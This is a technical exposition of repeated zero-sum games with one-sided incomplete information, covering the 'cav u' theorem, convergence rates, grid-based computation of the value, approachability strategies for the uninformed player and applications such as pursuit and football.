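**So the payoff soon stays close to u.** If Player 1 used x̄ in every state, her expected payoff at this stage would be at most u(p_t), since Player 2 is playing optimally in G(p_t). Using x_k instead changes her payoff in state k by at most M Σ_i |x_k(i) − x̄(i)|, where M is the largest absolute payoff. Her expected stage payoff is therefore at most u(p_t) plus M times the expected movement of the belief.

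Now u(p_t) ≤ cav u(p_t), and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a concave function over random points is at most its value at their mean. The mean of p_t is p, so E[u(p_t)] ≤ cav u(p). Averaging over the stages and inserting the bound on movement gives

v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √T.

Since v_T(p) is also at least cav u(p), it converges to cav u(p). In *“Cav u” and the Dual Game*, De Meyer and Rosenberg (1999) derive the same limit using Fenchel duality, which describes a concave function by its tangent planes instead of its values.

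### One strategy for Player 2

Player 2's reply in this proof works only if he knows Player 1's strategy. For the uniform value, he needs a single strategy that works against every strategy of hers.

Renault gives a simple strategy in which Player 2 chooses a block length T and plays an optimal strategy for the T-stage game. At the end of each block, he forgets everything he has seen and starts the same strategy again.

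Player 2 can discard what he has learned after each block without weakening his guarantee. Let b_k be the most that Player 1 can average against his block strategy when the state is k. She knows the state, so she can choose her best reply in each state separately, and because his strategy is optimal, Σ_k p_k b_k = v_T(p). Whatever happened in earlier blocks, she cannot average more than b_k in state k in any later block. Since the state was drawn with probabilities p, her expected average in every block is at most v_T(p). In a game of n stages, an unfinished last block raises the overall average by at most 2MT/n.

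Player 2 can therefore guarantee v_T(p) for any T, and by the error bound a large enough T brings this as close to cav u(p) as he wants. Player 1 can guarantee cav u(p), so cav u(p) is the uniform value. In Game C at even odds, M is 4 and the bound is 1 + 4/√T, so Player 2 can hold Player 1 to at most 1.1 by playing in blocks of 1,600 stages. Finding an optimal strategy for a 1,600-stage game is hard, so in practice Player 2 would use an adaptive strategy based on Blackwell's approachability.

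### How large the error is

The bound allows v_T(p) to exceed its limit by an amount of order 1/√T. In many games the true excess is much smaller. In Game A it is zero at every length. But in 1971 Shmuel Zamir found a game in which the excess really is of order 1/√T, so nobody can improve the rate in general. Sandomirskiy gives its matrices:

state 1: [3 −1; −3 1], state 2: [2 −2; −2 2].

In both matrices the bottom row is the negative of the top row. If neither player knows the state, Player 1 can secure 0 by flipping a coin to choose her row. Player 2 can hold her to 0 by playing Left with probability (2 − p)/4, so u(p) = 0 at every prior and cav u is also 0. Anything Player 1 earns in the T-stage game comes from her temporary information advantage.

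To see where the square root comes from, suppose the states are equally likely and Player 1 plays Top with probability (1 + δ)/2 in state 1 and (1 − δ)/2 in state 2, for some small δ. She gains (3δ − 2δ)/2 = δ/2 against Left and (−δ + 2δ)/2 = δ/2 against Right. Each stage moves Player 2's belief up or down by δ/2, so over T stages the belief typically moves about δ√T/2. For her advantage to last the whole game, δ can be at most roughly 1/√T, which makes her gain per stage of the same order.

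This works because Player 1 gains from even the smallest leak of information. But Sandomirskiy shows that the total gain is bounded if Player 2 has only a few strategies to switch between. Suppose u is 0 at every prior, and Q strategies are enough for Player 2 to play optimally in the average game at all priors. Then Player 1's total gain over any number of stages is at most DQ, where D is again the largest difference between two states' payoffs in the same cell. The excess in the average payoff is therefore at most DQ/T.

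Victor Domansky and Victoria Kreps solved an example with the matrices [1 0; 0 −1] and [−1 0; 0 1]. Player 2 needs only two strategies in the average game, Right if state 1 is more likely and Left if it is not. If Player 1 reveals only a little about the state, his choice of column usually stays the same and she gains nothing. When the states are equally likely, her best strategy is to reveal the state at once by playing Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2. This earns her 1/2 at the first stage and nothing afterwards, so her average payoff per stage in the T-stage game is 1/(2T).

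Sandomirskiy also proves a near-converse. If u is 0 everywhere and Player 2's optimal strategy is unique and varies with p over some interval of priors, as in Zamir's game, then under Sandomirskiy's conditions the total gain grows like √T. One can therefore tell a good deal about the speed of convergence from the average games alone.

The number of states matters too. If d states are equally likely, the sum Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) equals √(d − 1), which makes the bound useless when d is larger than the number of stages. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities*, replaces it with

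v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M √(2H(p)/T),

where H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k is the entropy of the prior, with natural logarithms. Entropy measures how much there is to learn about the state, and Player 2 cannot learn more than that in total. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, converts the information he gains at a stage into a limit on how far his belief moves. The rest of the argument runs as before, with a budget of information in place of a budget of squared movement.

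Entropy is at most log d. For 1,000 equally likely states, the older bound guarantees an error of at most M/10 after 99,900 stages, and Neyman's does so after 1,382. For two or three equally likely states, the older bound is slightly better. Neyman also shows that the dependence on log d cannot be improved beyond a constant factor. He combines many independent copies of Zamir's game, lets Player 1 choose which copy counts at each stage, and gets an error of at least a constant times M√(log d/T) whenever d is at most 2^T.

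### If only Player 2 knows the state

Swapping the players' roles gives the value when Player 2 is the informed one. Seen from his side, he maximises the payoffs −G_k, and the non-revealing value is −u(p). The theorem gives him cav(−u)(p) in the long run. Turning the smallest concave function above −u upside down produces the largest convex function below u, which is the convexification vex u. The uniform value is therefore vex u(p). Player 2 can secure it at every length, so this time v_T(p) approaches its limit from below:

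vex u(p) − M Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √T ≤ v_T(p) ≤ vex u(p).

When only player 2 knows the state, the long-run value is the largest convex function of the prior that is nowhere above u. Player 2 splits the prior to make the average of u as small as possible.

| Game | u(p) | Only Player 1 knows: cav u(p) | Only Player 2 knows: vex u(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −p(1 − p) | 0 | −p(1 − p) |
| B | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) | 0 |
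| C | min(4p, 4 − 4p, \|4p − 2\|) | min(4p, 1, 4 − 4p) | 0 |

The roles of Games A and B reverse when Player 2 is the one who knows the state. In Game A, he hides what he knows and holds Player 1 to −1/4 when the states are equally likely. In Game B, he uses it openly, playing Right in state 1 and Left in state 2. Those columns contain only zeros, so he loses nothing by letting Player 1 infer the state from his moves.

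In Game C, u touches 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, and the string lies along the axis. At p = 1/2, Player 2 can get 0 by ignoring his knowledge and always playing Right. At p = 1/4, he would lose 1 in the average game, so he has to reveal something about the state. He can bring the payoff down to 0 either by revealing the state outright or by using a lottery that moves Player 1's belief to 0 or 1/2 with equal probability.

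### How far the theorem reaches

The proof uses the prior p throughout and assumes that both players know it. Sorin and Zamir (1985), in *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides*, study a game in which Player 1 knows the payoff matrix but is unsure what Player 2 believes about it. Such a game does not have a value in general, even though Player 1 knows the state. She cannot plan a splitting properly without knowing which belief she is splitting.

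The theorem also depends on the payoff being a long-run average, but an investor, for example, may also care about how much her profits fluctuate. Castellon Koltun and colleagues study how much of the theorem still holds for tail-measurable payoffs, which can depend on the state and the whole infinite play but do not change if finitely many moves change. The long-run average is tail measurable, but the discounted payoff is not, because it gives the first stage a fixed weight.

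For all such payoffs, the maxmin is still cav u(p), where u(p) is now the value of the infinite game in which neither player knows the state. Player 1's half of the proof barely changes, because she splits the prior once at the start and then plays without using her knowledge of the state.

The other half is harder, because there are no stage payoffs for Player 2 to optimise. He instead follows a nearly optimal strategy for the uninformed game at his current belief, and switches to a new one only when that belief has moved by a set amount. His posteriors form a martingale and converge, so with probability 1 he switches only finitely often. Play before the last switch lasts finitely many stages and does not affect the payoff. After the last switch, his belief hardly moves, so Player 1's play hardly depends on the state.

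To track his belief, however, Player 2 must know Player 1's strategy. With average payoffs, he could overcome this problem by repeating blocks. With general tail-measurable payoffs, he may be unable to overcome it, and then the minmax is larger than the maxmin, so the game has no value.

Castellon Koltun and colleagues show this with a game for two equally likely states. The players take turns, and each always chooses between the moves L and R. Only what they do infinitely often matters:

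| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 plays L infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Player 2 eventually stops playing L, Player 1 does not | −2 | 1 |
| Both eventually stop playing L | 0 | 0 |

If neither player knows the state and p is the probability of state 1, the three rows are worth 2 − 3p, 1 − 3p and 0. Player 1 secures 1 − 3p by playing L forever, which is best for her when p is at most 1/3. For p between 1/3 and 2/3, she plays R forever and the value is 0. Above 2/3, Player 2 plays L forever and the value is 2 − 3p. The concavification is a straight line from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 2/3, so it equals 1/4 at p = 1/2.

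Player 1 secures this 1/4 by splitting Player 2's belief that the state is 1 into 0 or 2/3. In state 1 she always plays R. In state 2 she tosses a coin once to choose between playing L for ever and playing R for ever. She plays L with overall probability 1/4, and her payoff is then at least 1. When she plays R, state 1 has probability 2/3, and her expected payoff is 0 whatever Player 2 does.

Now suppose Player 2 commits to a strategy first. Let q be the probability that he plays L infinitely often if Player 1 always plays R. Player 1 starts by playing R in both states. After long enough, she can tell with near certainty whether he will play L infinitely often, and waiting does not hurt her because a finite number of stages does not affect the long-run payoff. In state 1 she continues with R. In state 2 she continues with R if she expects him to play L infinitely often, and otherwise switches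 to L permanently.

Her expected payoff is then −q in state 1. In state 2 it is at least 2q + (1 − q), up to a small error in her prediction. Their mean is 1/2 for every q. Player 2 can hold her to 1/2 by always playing L, so the minmax is 1/2, twice the maxmin.

The difference arises because the informed player can reveal information late. If Player 2 knows her strategy, he can work out what it means that she hasn't yet revealed the state, and plan accordingly. Otherwise, she can hide the state until his intentions are clear, and he sees no payoffs during play from which he could learn to change course.

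The value can fail to exist even when very rare moves don't decide the payoff. Under the original rule, a player can play L infinitely often and still play it in a vanishing share of the stages. Castellon Koltun and colleagues change the rule so that L counts only if a player uses it in more than a tenth of his or her turns in the long run, measured as an upper limit. The maxmin and minmax stay the same. Which properties of a payoff function guarantee that the value exists is still an open problem.

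## Calculating the value and the strategies numerically

In Games A, B and C, u has a short formula and its concavification is easy to draw. With larger matrices, u usually has no short formula and its concavification is hard to draw, so the solver has to find cav u(p) from the values of u at selected priors. The "cav u" theorem doesn't include a procedure for computing cav u(p). Gilpin and Sandholm published one in 2008, about forty years after the theorem.

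The direct approach is to look for the posteriors p_s and weights λ_s that maximise Σ λ_s u(p_s) while averaging to the prior. General optimisation software handles this badly because the constraint multiplies unknown weights by unknown posteriors, which makes the problem non-convex, and because finding each u(p_s) requires solving a linear program. Fixing a list of candidate posteriors in advance removes both difficulties, since the values of u are then known and only the weights remain to be chosen.

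### The grid algorithm

For a game with K states, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a whole number C and list every prior whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/C.
2. At each grid point g, solve the matrix game G(g) by linear programming. Store u(g) and Player 1's optimal strategy.
3. Solve one more linear program for the weights α_g:

maximise Σ_g α_g u(g), subject to Σ_g α_g g(k) = p_k for every state k, with all α_g ≥ 0.

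The best total is the estimate of cav u(p), and the grid points with positive weight are the posteriors Player 1 should aim for. Summing the constraints over k shows that the weights sum to 1. The prior p need not be on the grid, because the grid includes the priors at which the state is certain, and every p is a mixture of those.

For Game C at p = 1/2 with C = 4, step 2 gives u = 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 at the five grid points. Step 3 puts weight 1/2 on each of the priors 1/4 and 3/4, which gives the exact value, 1.

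The grid has (C + K − 1 choose K − 1) points. Each point requires a linear program about as large as the stage game, and the last program has one variable per grid point. For a fixed number of states, the running time is therefore polynomial in C and in the number of moves, but it grows quickly with the number of states. At a spacing of 0.01, five states require about 4.6 million linear programs and ten states require more than four trillion.

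Player 1 never needs more signals than there are states, because the last program has K equality constraints, and a linear program with K equality constraints has an optimal solution with at most K positive variables. The simplex method finds such a solution, but an interior-point method may not. In Game C with C = 10, an interior-point method could spread the weight over 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, which is just as good but gives Player 1 a more complicated lottery than necessary.

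Gilpin and Sandholm allow K + 1 posteriors because Carathéodory's theorem gives that number for a point in K-dimensional space. But the prior has only K − 1 free coordinates, and *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) uses a standard fact about concavification to reduce the number to K. According to *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022), Kamenica and Gentzkow reached the same bound by applying the Fenchel–Bunt theorem, a sharper form of Carathéodory's, to the region under the graph.

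### Why the answer is only approximate

No linear program built from the payoffs by ordinary arithmetic can solve every game exactly. If the payoffs and the prior are rational, such a program has rational coefficients and therefore a rational solution. But Gilpin and Sandholm cite a game of Aumann and Maschler's in which Player 1's only optimal strategy uses irrational probabilities.

A small change to Game B shows how irrational numbers get in. Give Player 1 a third row that pays 0 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, whichever column Player 2 chooses. She can now get (1 − p)/2 safely or play the old game for p(1 − p), and mixing the two does not help, so

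u(p) = max(p(1 − p), (1 − p)/2).

The graph starts at height 1/2, falls in a straight line to p = 1/2 and then follows the curve p(1 − p). Its concave envelope runs in a straight line from the starting point until it touches that curve at p = t. The tangent to the curve at t meets the vertical axis at height t², so t² = 1/2 and t = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

At p = 1/2, Player 1 should therefore move the belief to 0 or to 1/√2, and the value is 1 − 1/√2, about 0.293. A grid can get arbitrarily close to 1/√2 without containing it. With only two states, a solver could find 1/√2 exactly by algebra, but it would need formulas for the pieces of u.

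### How large the grid error can be

Gilpin and Sandholm rescale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, set C to 1/ε rounded up, and state that the answer falls short of cav u(p) by at most ε. Their proof moves each of the best posteriors to the nearest grid point and keeps the weights. But the rounded posteriors may no longer average to the prior, and then they violate the constraints of the last linear program.

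In Game C at p = 0.4, for instance, the best posteriors are 1/4 with weight 0.7 and 3/4 with weight 0.3. On a grid of thirds they round to 1/3 and 2/3, which moves their weighted mean from 0.4 to 0.433.

The repair replaces each posterior with a lottery over nearby grid points that has the same mean. On the grid of thirds, the posterior 1/4 becomes 0 with probability 1/4 and 1/3 with probability 3/4. The posterior 3/4 becomes 2/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. The overall mean is still 0.4.

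The following method constructs such a lottery for any number of states. Let q be a posterior, and let f_k be the fractional part of C q_k. The numbers C q_k add up to C, so the f_k add up to a whole number m. Place intervals of lengths f_1, f_2, … end to end from 0 to m. Draw r uniformly between 0 and 1. Round C q_k up if the interval for state k contains one of the points r, r + 1, …, r + m − 1, and down otherwise. Exactly m numbers are rounded up, so the rounded numbers still add up to C, and dividing them by C gives a grid point. The mean of the lottery is q because each C q_k is rounded up with probability f_k.

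State k's probability changes by (1 − f_k)/C when it goes up and by f_k/C when it goes down. The expected change is 2f_k(1 − f_k)/C, which is at most 1/(2C). Over all K states the expected total change is at most K/(2C). As shown earlier, u changes by at most D/2 times the total change in the prior, where D is the largest difference between two states' payoffs in the same cell. The lottery therefore costs Player 1 at most

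DK/(4C).

The same bound applies to the average over all her posteriors, and so to the algorithm's answer.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, D is at most 1 and the bound is K/(4C). For up to four states, this is no larger than the 1/C that Gilpin and Sandholm state, so their guarantee holds even though their proof fails. With five or more states, this argument guarantees an error of at most ε only if C is at least K/(4ε). For five states and ε = 0.01, that raises C from 100 to 125 and the number of linear programs from 4.6 million to 11 million. One of their lemmas sets C to K/ε instead, which is more than enough.

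### False signs of convergence

In Game C, D is 4 and K is 2, so the error is at most 2/C. At p = 1/2 the true value is 1, and the algorithm gives the following answers.

| Grid spacing | Answer | Actual error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1/10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1/20 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

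Halving the grid spacing to see whether the answer changes is a common check, but it fails here. The answer is 20% too low with a spacing of 1/5 and stays the same with a spacing of 1/10, because u peaks at 1/4, halfway between the grid points 0.2 and 0.3, and is 0.8 at both.

Missing this sharp peak by 0.05 gives a value 0.2 too low, while missing the smooth peak of Game B by the same amount gives a value only 0.0025 too low. Sharp peaks are fairly common, since Player 1 often wants the posteriors at which Player 2 is indifferent between two replies.

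A solver should therefore stop when the error bound is small enough, whether or not the answer has settled. Looking for the corners directly often takes less computation. The linear program returns Left as Player 2's best column at p = 0.2 and Right at p = 0.3. Player 1 plays Bottom at both points, so Player 2 loses 4p with Left and 2 − 4p with Right. These losses are equal at p = 1/4, and adding 1/4 and its mirror image, 3/4, to the grid of tenths makes the answer exact.

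### Many states

A better algorithm might avoid the explosion in the number of grid points, but only within limits. In *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015) study a one-shot problem in which an informed outsider, who wants to maximise the row player's payoff, sends the same signal to both players before they play a matrix game. The outsider's problem is the same optimisation as cav u(p), so their results apply here.

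Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) had reached a similar conclusion from the stronger assumption that no fast algorithm can find a large clique hidden in a random graph. Under that assumption, Bhaskar and colleagues also rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every fixed ε.

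These results concern games in which the numbers of states and moves grow together. If Player 1 has only a few rows, a solver can put the grid on her strategies instead of on the beliefs. Fix a finite list of row strategies x, and let b_x(k) be the probability that the state is k and she uses x. Then solve

maximise Σ_x z_x, subject to z_x ≤ Σ_k b_x(k) Σ_i x_i G_k(i,j) for every x and every column j, and Σ_x b_x(k) = p_k for every k, with all b_x(k) ≥ 0.

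Here z_x is the part of the payoff that she secures when she uses x. The program has K + 1 variables per strategy, so its size grows linearly with the number of states. Player 1 can always secure the amount it returns, and that amount is exact if the list contains her optimal strategies at the best posteriors. In Game C, the list needs only "always Top" and "always Bottom". The solution gives Top the probabilities 3/8 and 1/8, which is the 3:1 lottery, and the answer is exactly 1, without using a grid of beliefs.

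*Signaling in Quasipolynomial time* (2014) uses a related idea for games with many moves. Every matrix game has nearly optimal strategies that mix evenly over a short list of moves, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The algorithm goes through all such strategies, finds the beliefs that suit each one, and combines the beliefs in a linear program. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning the exponent grows slowly with the size of the game. *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling* (2015) derives a similar result from a more general framework. Given the hardness results, a much faster method for all games is unlikely, but Bhaskar and colleagues find a polynomial-time scheme for a class of games whose payoffs satisfy a smoothness condition.

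### Playing as Player 1

The weights α_g define the splitting Player 1 needs. In state k, she draws a grid point g with probability α_g g(k)/p_k and then repeats the optimal strategy for G(g) that the solver stored in step 2.

Suppose a solver uses the grid of tenths for Game C and puts weight 1/2 on each of 0.3 and 0.7. Player 1 then chooses at the start whether to play Top forever or Bottom forever. She chooses Top with probability 0.7 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. If Player 2 sees Top at every stage, he assigns probability 0.7 to state 1, and Left, Middle and Right give Player 1 expected payoffs of 2.8, 1.2 and 0.8. Player 1 therefore secures 0.8, as the algorithm computed. This is 0.2 below the game's value, entirely because she reveals slightly too little.

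### Playing as Player 2

Player 2 has a harder task, because in Game C at p = 1/2 no fixed mix of columns holds Player 1 to the value of the game. If Player 2 plays Left, Middle and Right with probabilities a, b and c, Player 1 can get 4a + 2c by playing Top in state 1 and 4b + 2c by playing Bottom in state 2. The average is 2(a + b + c) = 2 for every mix, which is twice the value.

The uninformed player can do better by reacting to what he sees. He does not know what he has lost, but he knows all the matrices and sees both moves, so he can calculate what he would have lost so far in each state. Let w(k) be his average loss over the first t stages if the state is k. He tries to keep all K averages low at once.

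Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, gives a condition under which a player can force the average payoff vector to a target set. Suppose the current average w lies outside the set, and let π be the nearest point in the set. The player needs a mixed move whose expected payoff vector, whatever the opponent does, lies on or beyond the flat surface through π perpendicular to the line from w to π. If he has such a move for every w outside the set, playing the one for the current average at each stage brings the average to the set. For convex sets the condition is also necessary.

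Kohlberg (1975), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, used this result to build an optimal strategy for Player 2. The construction starts from a straight line or flat surface that touches the graph of cav u at the prior and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let z_k be its height where state k is certain, so that

Σ_k p_k z_k = cav u(p), and Σ_k q_k z_k ≥ u(q) for every prior q.

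The target set consists of all vectors in which the average loss in state k is at most z_k for every k. If Player 2 reaches this set, his expected loss is at most Σ_k p_k z_k, the value of the game.

At each stage he does the following.

1. For each state, compute the excess e(k), which is w(k) − z_k if that is positive and 0 otherwise.
2. If every excess is 0, play any column.
3. Otherwise, divide the excesses by their sum to get weights q_k, and play an optimal strategy for the average game G(q).

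To check Blackwell's condition, let g(k) be the expected loss in state k at the next stage. If Player 2 plays optimally in G(q), then Σ_k q_k g(k) ≤ u(q), whatever row Player 1 chooses. Since u(q) ≤ Σ_k q_k z_k, it follows that Σ_k e(k)(g(k) − z_k) ≤ 0, which is the condition for this target set. The weights q only show in which states Player 2 has been losing too much, and are not a belief about the state, although they look like one.

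The speed follows from a short calculation, which Renault gives in full. Let d_t be the distance from the average to the target set after t stages, and let M now be the greatest Euclidean length of any payoff vector. When the new payoff vector enters the average, Blackwell's condition removes the term that could push the average outwards, leaving

E[(t + 1)² d_{t+1}²] ≤ E[t² d_t²] + 4M².

After T stages, E[T² d_T²] is at most 4M²T, so the expected distance is at most 2M/√T. Player 2 therefore keeps his expected average loss at or below cav u(p) + 2M/√T. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, also shows that in a single play of the game, the probability that the average is ever more than η from the target set after stage N is at most 8M²/(η²N). Perchet extends the method to players who see only random signals about each other's moves.

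### Several stages of Game C

In Game C, the graph of cav u is flat at height 1 at p = 1/2, so Player 2 aims to hold both averages to 1 or less. As before, his best column is Left when the weight on state 1 is below 1/4, Right when it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and Middle when it is above 3/4. Suppose he starts with Left, which is a bad choice, and Player 1 chooses her rows erratically.

| Stage | Column | Row | Loss in state 1, state 2 | Averages so far |
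|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Top | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| 2 | Middle | Top | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | Right | Top | 2, −2 | 2, 0.67 |
| 4 | Middle | Bottom | 0, 4 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 5 | Right | Bottom | −2, 2 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| 6 | Left | Top | 4, 0 | 1.33, 1.33 |
| 7 | Right | Bottom | −2, 2 | 0.86, 1.43 |
| 8 | Left | Bottom | 4, 0 | 1.25, 1.25 |

After stage 1, only the average in state 1 is above its target, so he plays Middle, which has a payoff of 0 in that state. After stage 2, both averages are above target by the same amount, the weights are equal, and he plays Right. From then on he alternates between Right and whichever column offsets the resulting excess. The effect of the first two stages on the averages fades, and after 100 stages both are 1.02.

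The rule is even simpler if he opens with Right and plays it again whenever both averages are on target. He follows each Right with Middle if he saw Top and with Left if he saw Bottom. His losses over each pair of stages total 2 in both states, so after any even number of stages both averages are exactly 1, whatever Player 1 has done.

The general bound is much looser. In Game C, M is 4, so the bound allows an excess of 0.8 after 100 stages and guarantees 1.1 only after 6,400 stages. The block strategy described earlier guarantees 1.1 with blocks of 1,600 stages, but it requires an optimal strategy for a 1,600-stage game, whereas Blackwell's method requires solving one small matrix game per stage.

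### Getting the target from the grid

When cav u has no formula, the dual of the algorithm's last linear program gives the numbers z_k. It minimises Σ_k p_k z_k subject to Σ_k g(k) z_k ≥ u(g) at every grid point g. The resulting surface is at least as high as u at the grid points but may fall below it between them, in which case Player 2 cannot achieve the z_k he is aiming for. On the grid of tenths, for example, the dual gives z = (0.8, 0.8) for Game C, although Player 1 can secure 1.

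Raising every z_k by the error bound DK/(4C) fixes this. The raised surface lies on or above u everywhere, by the lottery argument, so Blackwell's condition holds. In Game C with tenths, the bound is 0.2 and the corrected target is (1, 1). In general, Player 2 then concedes at most cav u(p) + DK/(4C) + 2M/√T.

### Why Player 2 cannot rely on his posterior

Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, rule out the posterior as a guide for the uninformed player, Player 2, because it depends on Player 1's strategy. This excludes the seemingly simpler method of playing the best column against the posterior, as Player 2 does in the proof of the "cav u" theorem.

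Suppose that in Game C Player 2 assumes Player 1 is using the optimal 3:1 lottery. Whichever row he sees, he then expects to lose 1 by playing Right, which is the least he can hope for, so he may as well play it every time. But if Player 1 is always playing Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, Player 2 loses 2 at every stage by playing Right. He sees one row repeated forever, as he would under the lottery, so he cannot detect his mistake.

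To be safe after seeing Top, Player 2 has to mix Right and Middle evenly, and he then loses 1 on average in either state. From the belief of 3/4 he can work out only that both columns are optimal, not how often to play each. If Player 1 switches rows halfway through, Player 2 can't compute a belief, because the assumed lottery assigns probability zero to a switch and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. He can still compute the running averages w(k), because they depend only on the matrices and the moves he has seen.

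### Larger games with one informed player

Since 2008, much of the computational work has moved to games in which the players' positions also change, as in a chase. A uniform grid over beliefs and positions would be enormous. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) gives the first algorithm for discounted games in which pursuers look for an evader who always knows where they are. The algorithm computes a value for each combination of the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader, and improves these values step by step.

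Later algorithms reduce computation by concentrating on the beliefs that matter. The method in *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value and tightens them at beliefs it reaches by simulating play. The gap between the bounds shows how accurate the answer is, which is a more reliable test than whether the answer has stopped changing. It handles continuous positions and a player who observes the world through a neural network.

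The informed player's strategy is often easier to compute than the opponent's. In *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Kartik and Nayyar (2019) work backwards from the last stage of a game in which one player knows everything and both can influence the state. This gives the value and a strategy for the informed player that depends only on her private information and the shared belief.

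*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the limit on the number of signals to solve differential games, in which players steer continuously through space and have infinitely many possible moves. The paper assumes that at any given belief each player has a best action that requires no randomising. The informed player then needs only one action per posterior, and so at most as many actions as there are states. Her opponent may need one more, because his calculation uses a vector of losses, one per state, instead of probabilities that must add up to 1.

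Ghimire and colleagues' main example is a play in American football, with eleven players on each side and ten time steps. The offence knows whether it will run through the middle or throw, and the defence doesn't. If every player could choose from ten accelerations in each direction, the game tree would have about 10^440 paths. With two actions per step for the offence and three for the defence, there are only 1,024 action sequences for the offence and 59,049 for the defence, and a laptop finds both strategies in 30 minutes. In the computed strategy, the offence hides its choice for the first half-second. The strategies are not proven optimal, because the solver searches a non-convex problem and the researchers only estimate how much a perfect opponent could gain against them.

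The example also shows that movement affects when Player 1 reveals what she knows. In a repeated game with fixed matrices, she can draw her one lottery at the start. Hexner's game is a race towards a target that only she knows. She heads for the average of the possible targets until a critical moment, then fully reveals the true one. The method requires predictable movement. If random disturbances affect the positions or what the players see, Player 1 can no longer set Player 2's belief precisely, and the calculation gives only a bound on the value.

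Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, handle disturbances by re-solving the rest of the game at every step. They restrict the problem to linear motion and quadratic costs, where standard control formulas give the best movements for a given set of lotteries. The solver then adjusts the lotteries by gradient descent. It solves Hexner's game in under a minute, compared with five minutes for the football method.

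In a second test, a drone tries to land while an adversary whose speed varies at random tries to stop it. Each solution takes 72 milliseconds on average, within the game's 100-millisecond time step, although some take longer. Solving again at each step lowers the drone's average cost slightly but measurably over 1,600 runs. The solver computes only the informed player's strategy. The uninformed player's problem benefits less from the linear and quadratic structure, and a fast method for it is left to future work.

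## Games with a fixed number of stages or discounting

As before, only Player 1 knows the state, and both players see each other's moves. The long-run value cav u(p) understates what Player 1 can get in a short game. In Game B at even odds, the limit is 1/4, but the value of the one-stage game is 1/2 because Player 2 has no later stage in which to use what he learns. To find the exact value of a game with T stages, a solver works backwards from the last stage, using Player 2's belief about the state to summarise the play so far.

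### The recursive formula

Totals are easier to handle than averages here, so write V_T(p) for T v_T(p), with V_0 = 0. Suppose Player 1 opens with row probabilities x_k in state k. Row i then appears with overall probability x̄(i) and moves the belief from p to a posterior p_i. Against the worst column, her expected payoff at this stage is

g(x) = min_j Σ_k p_k Σ_i x_k(i) G_k(i,j).

The recursive formula is

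V_{T+1}(p) = max_x [g(x) + Σ_i x̄(i) V_T(p_i)].

Player 1 can secure the right-hand side by playing the best x and then, after row i, an optimal strategy for the T-stage game with prior p_i. Player 2's column affects the first-stage payoff but not the posterior, so he cannot reduce the second term. She cannot secure more, because if Player 2 knows her strategy, he can answer x with the column that is worst for her and then hold her to V_T(p_i) for the rest of the game.

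In *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information: the dependent case*, Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton write the formula for any stage weights, which covers both fixed lengths and discounting. If the first stage has weight θ, the value is the maximum of θ g(x) plus 1 − θ times the expected value of the remaining game. They point out that only the informed player can build a strategy from the formula, because Player 2 cannot compute the posterior.

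### How v_T depends on the prior and the length

The value v_T(p) is concave in p. For any strategy of Player 2, let b_k be the highest average payoff Player 1 can get against it in state k. Player 1 knows the state, so her best expected payoff against that strategy is Σ_k p_k b_k, which is linear in p. The value is the minimum of these linear functions over all of Player 2's strategies, so it is concave.

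The value also never rises with T. Renault suggests a proof by induction from concavity, which runs as follows. Suppose v_T ≤ v_{T−1} at every prior, and let x be optimal at the first stage of the game with T + 1 stages. Then

(T + 1) v_{T+1}(p) = g(x) + (T − 1) Σ_i x̄(i) v_T(p_i) + Σ_i x̄(i) v_T(p_i).

By the induction hypothesis, the first two terms are at most g(x) + (T − 1) Σ_i x̄(i) v_{T−1}(p_i), which is at most T v_T(p) by the recursive formula. The last term is at most v_T(p) by concavity, so the total is at most (T + 1) v_T(p). The same argument with T = 1 proves the base case.

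The second property depends on the players seeing each other's moves. *A note on repeated games with non-monotonic value* (1997) gives a game whose value per stage is lower with two stages than with one, but higher with three than with two. The players' signals in that game do not depend on the state.

### Game B by hand

In Game B, Player 1 loses nothing by considering only plans that give her the same payoff whether Player 2 chooses Left or Right. Suppose Left would give her more than Right, so that Player 2 would choose Right. She can then shift her plan gradually towards "always Bottom", which maximises her payoff from Right and, because it reveals nothing, also gives her the best prospects for later stages. Her overall payoff therefore never falls during the shift, and she can stop when the two columns give her the same payoff. If Right would give her more, she shifts towards "always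 Top" instead.

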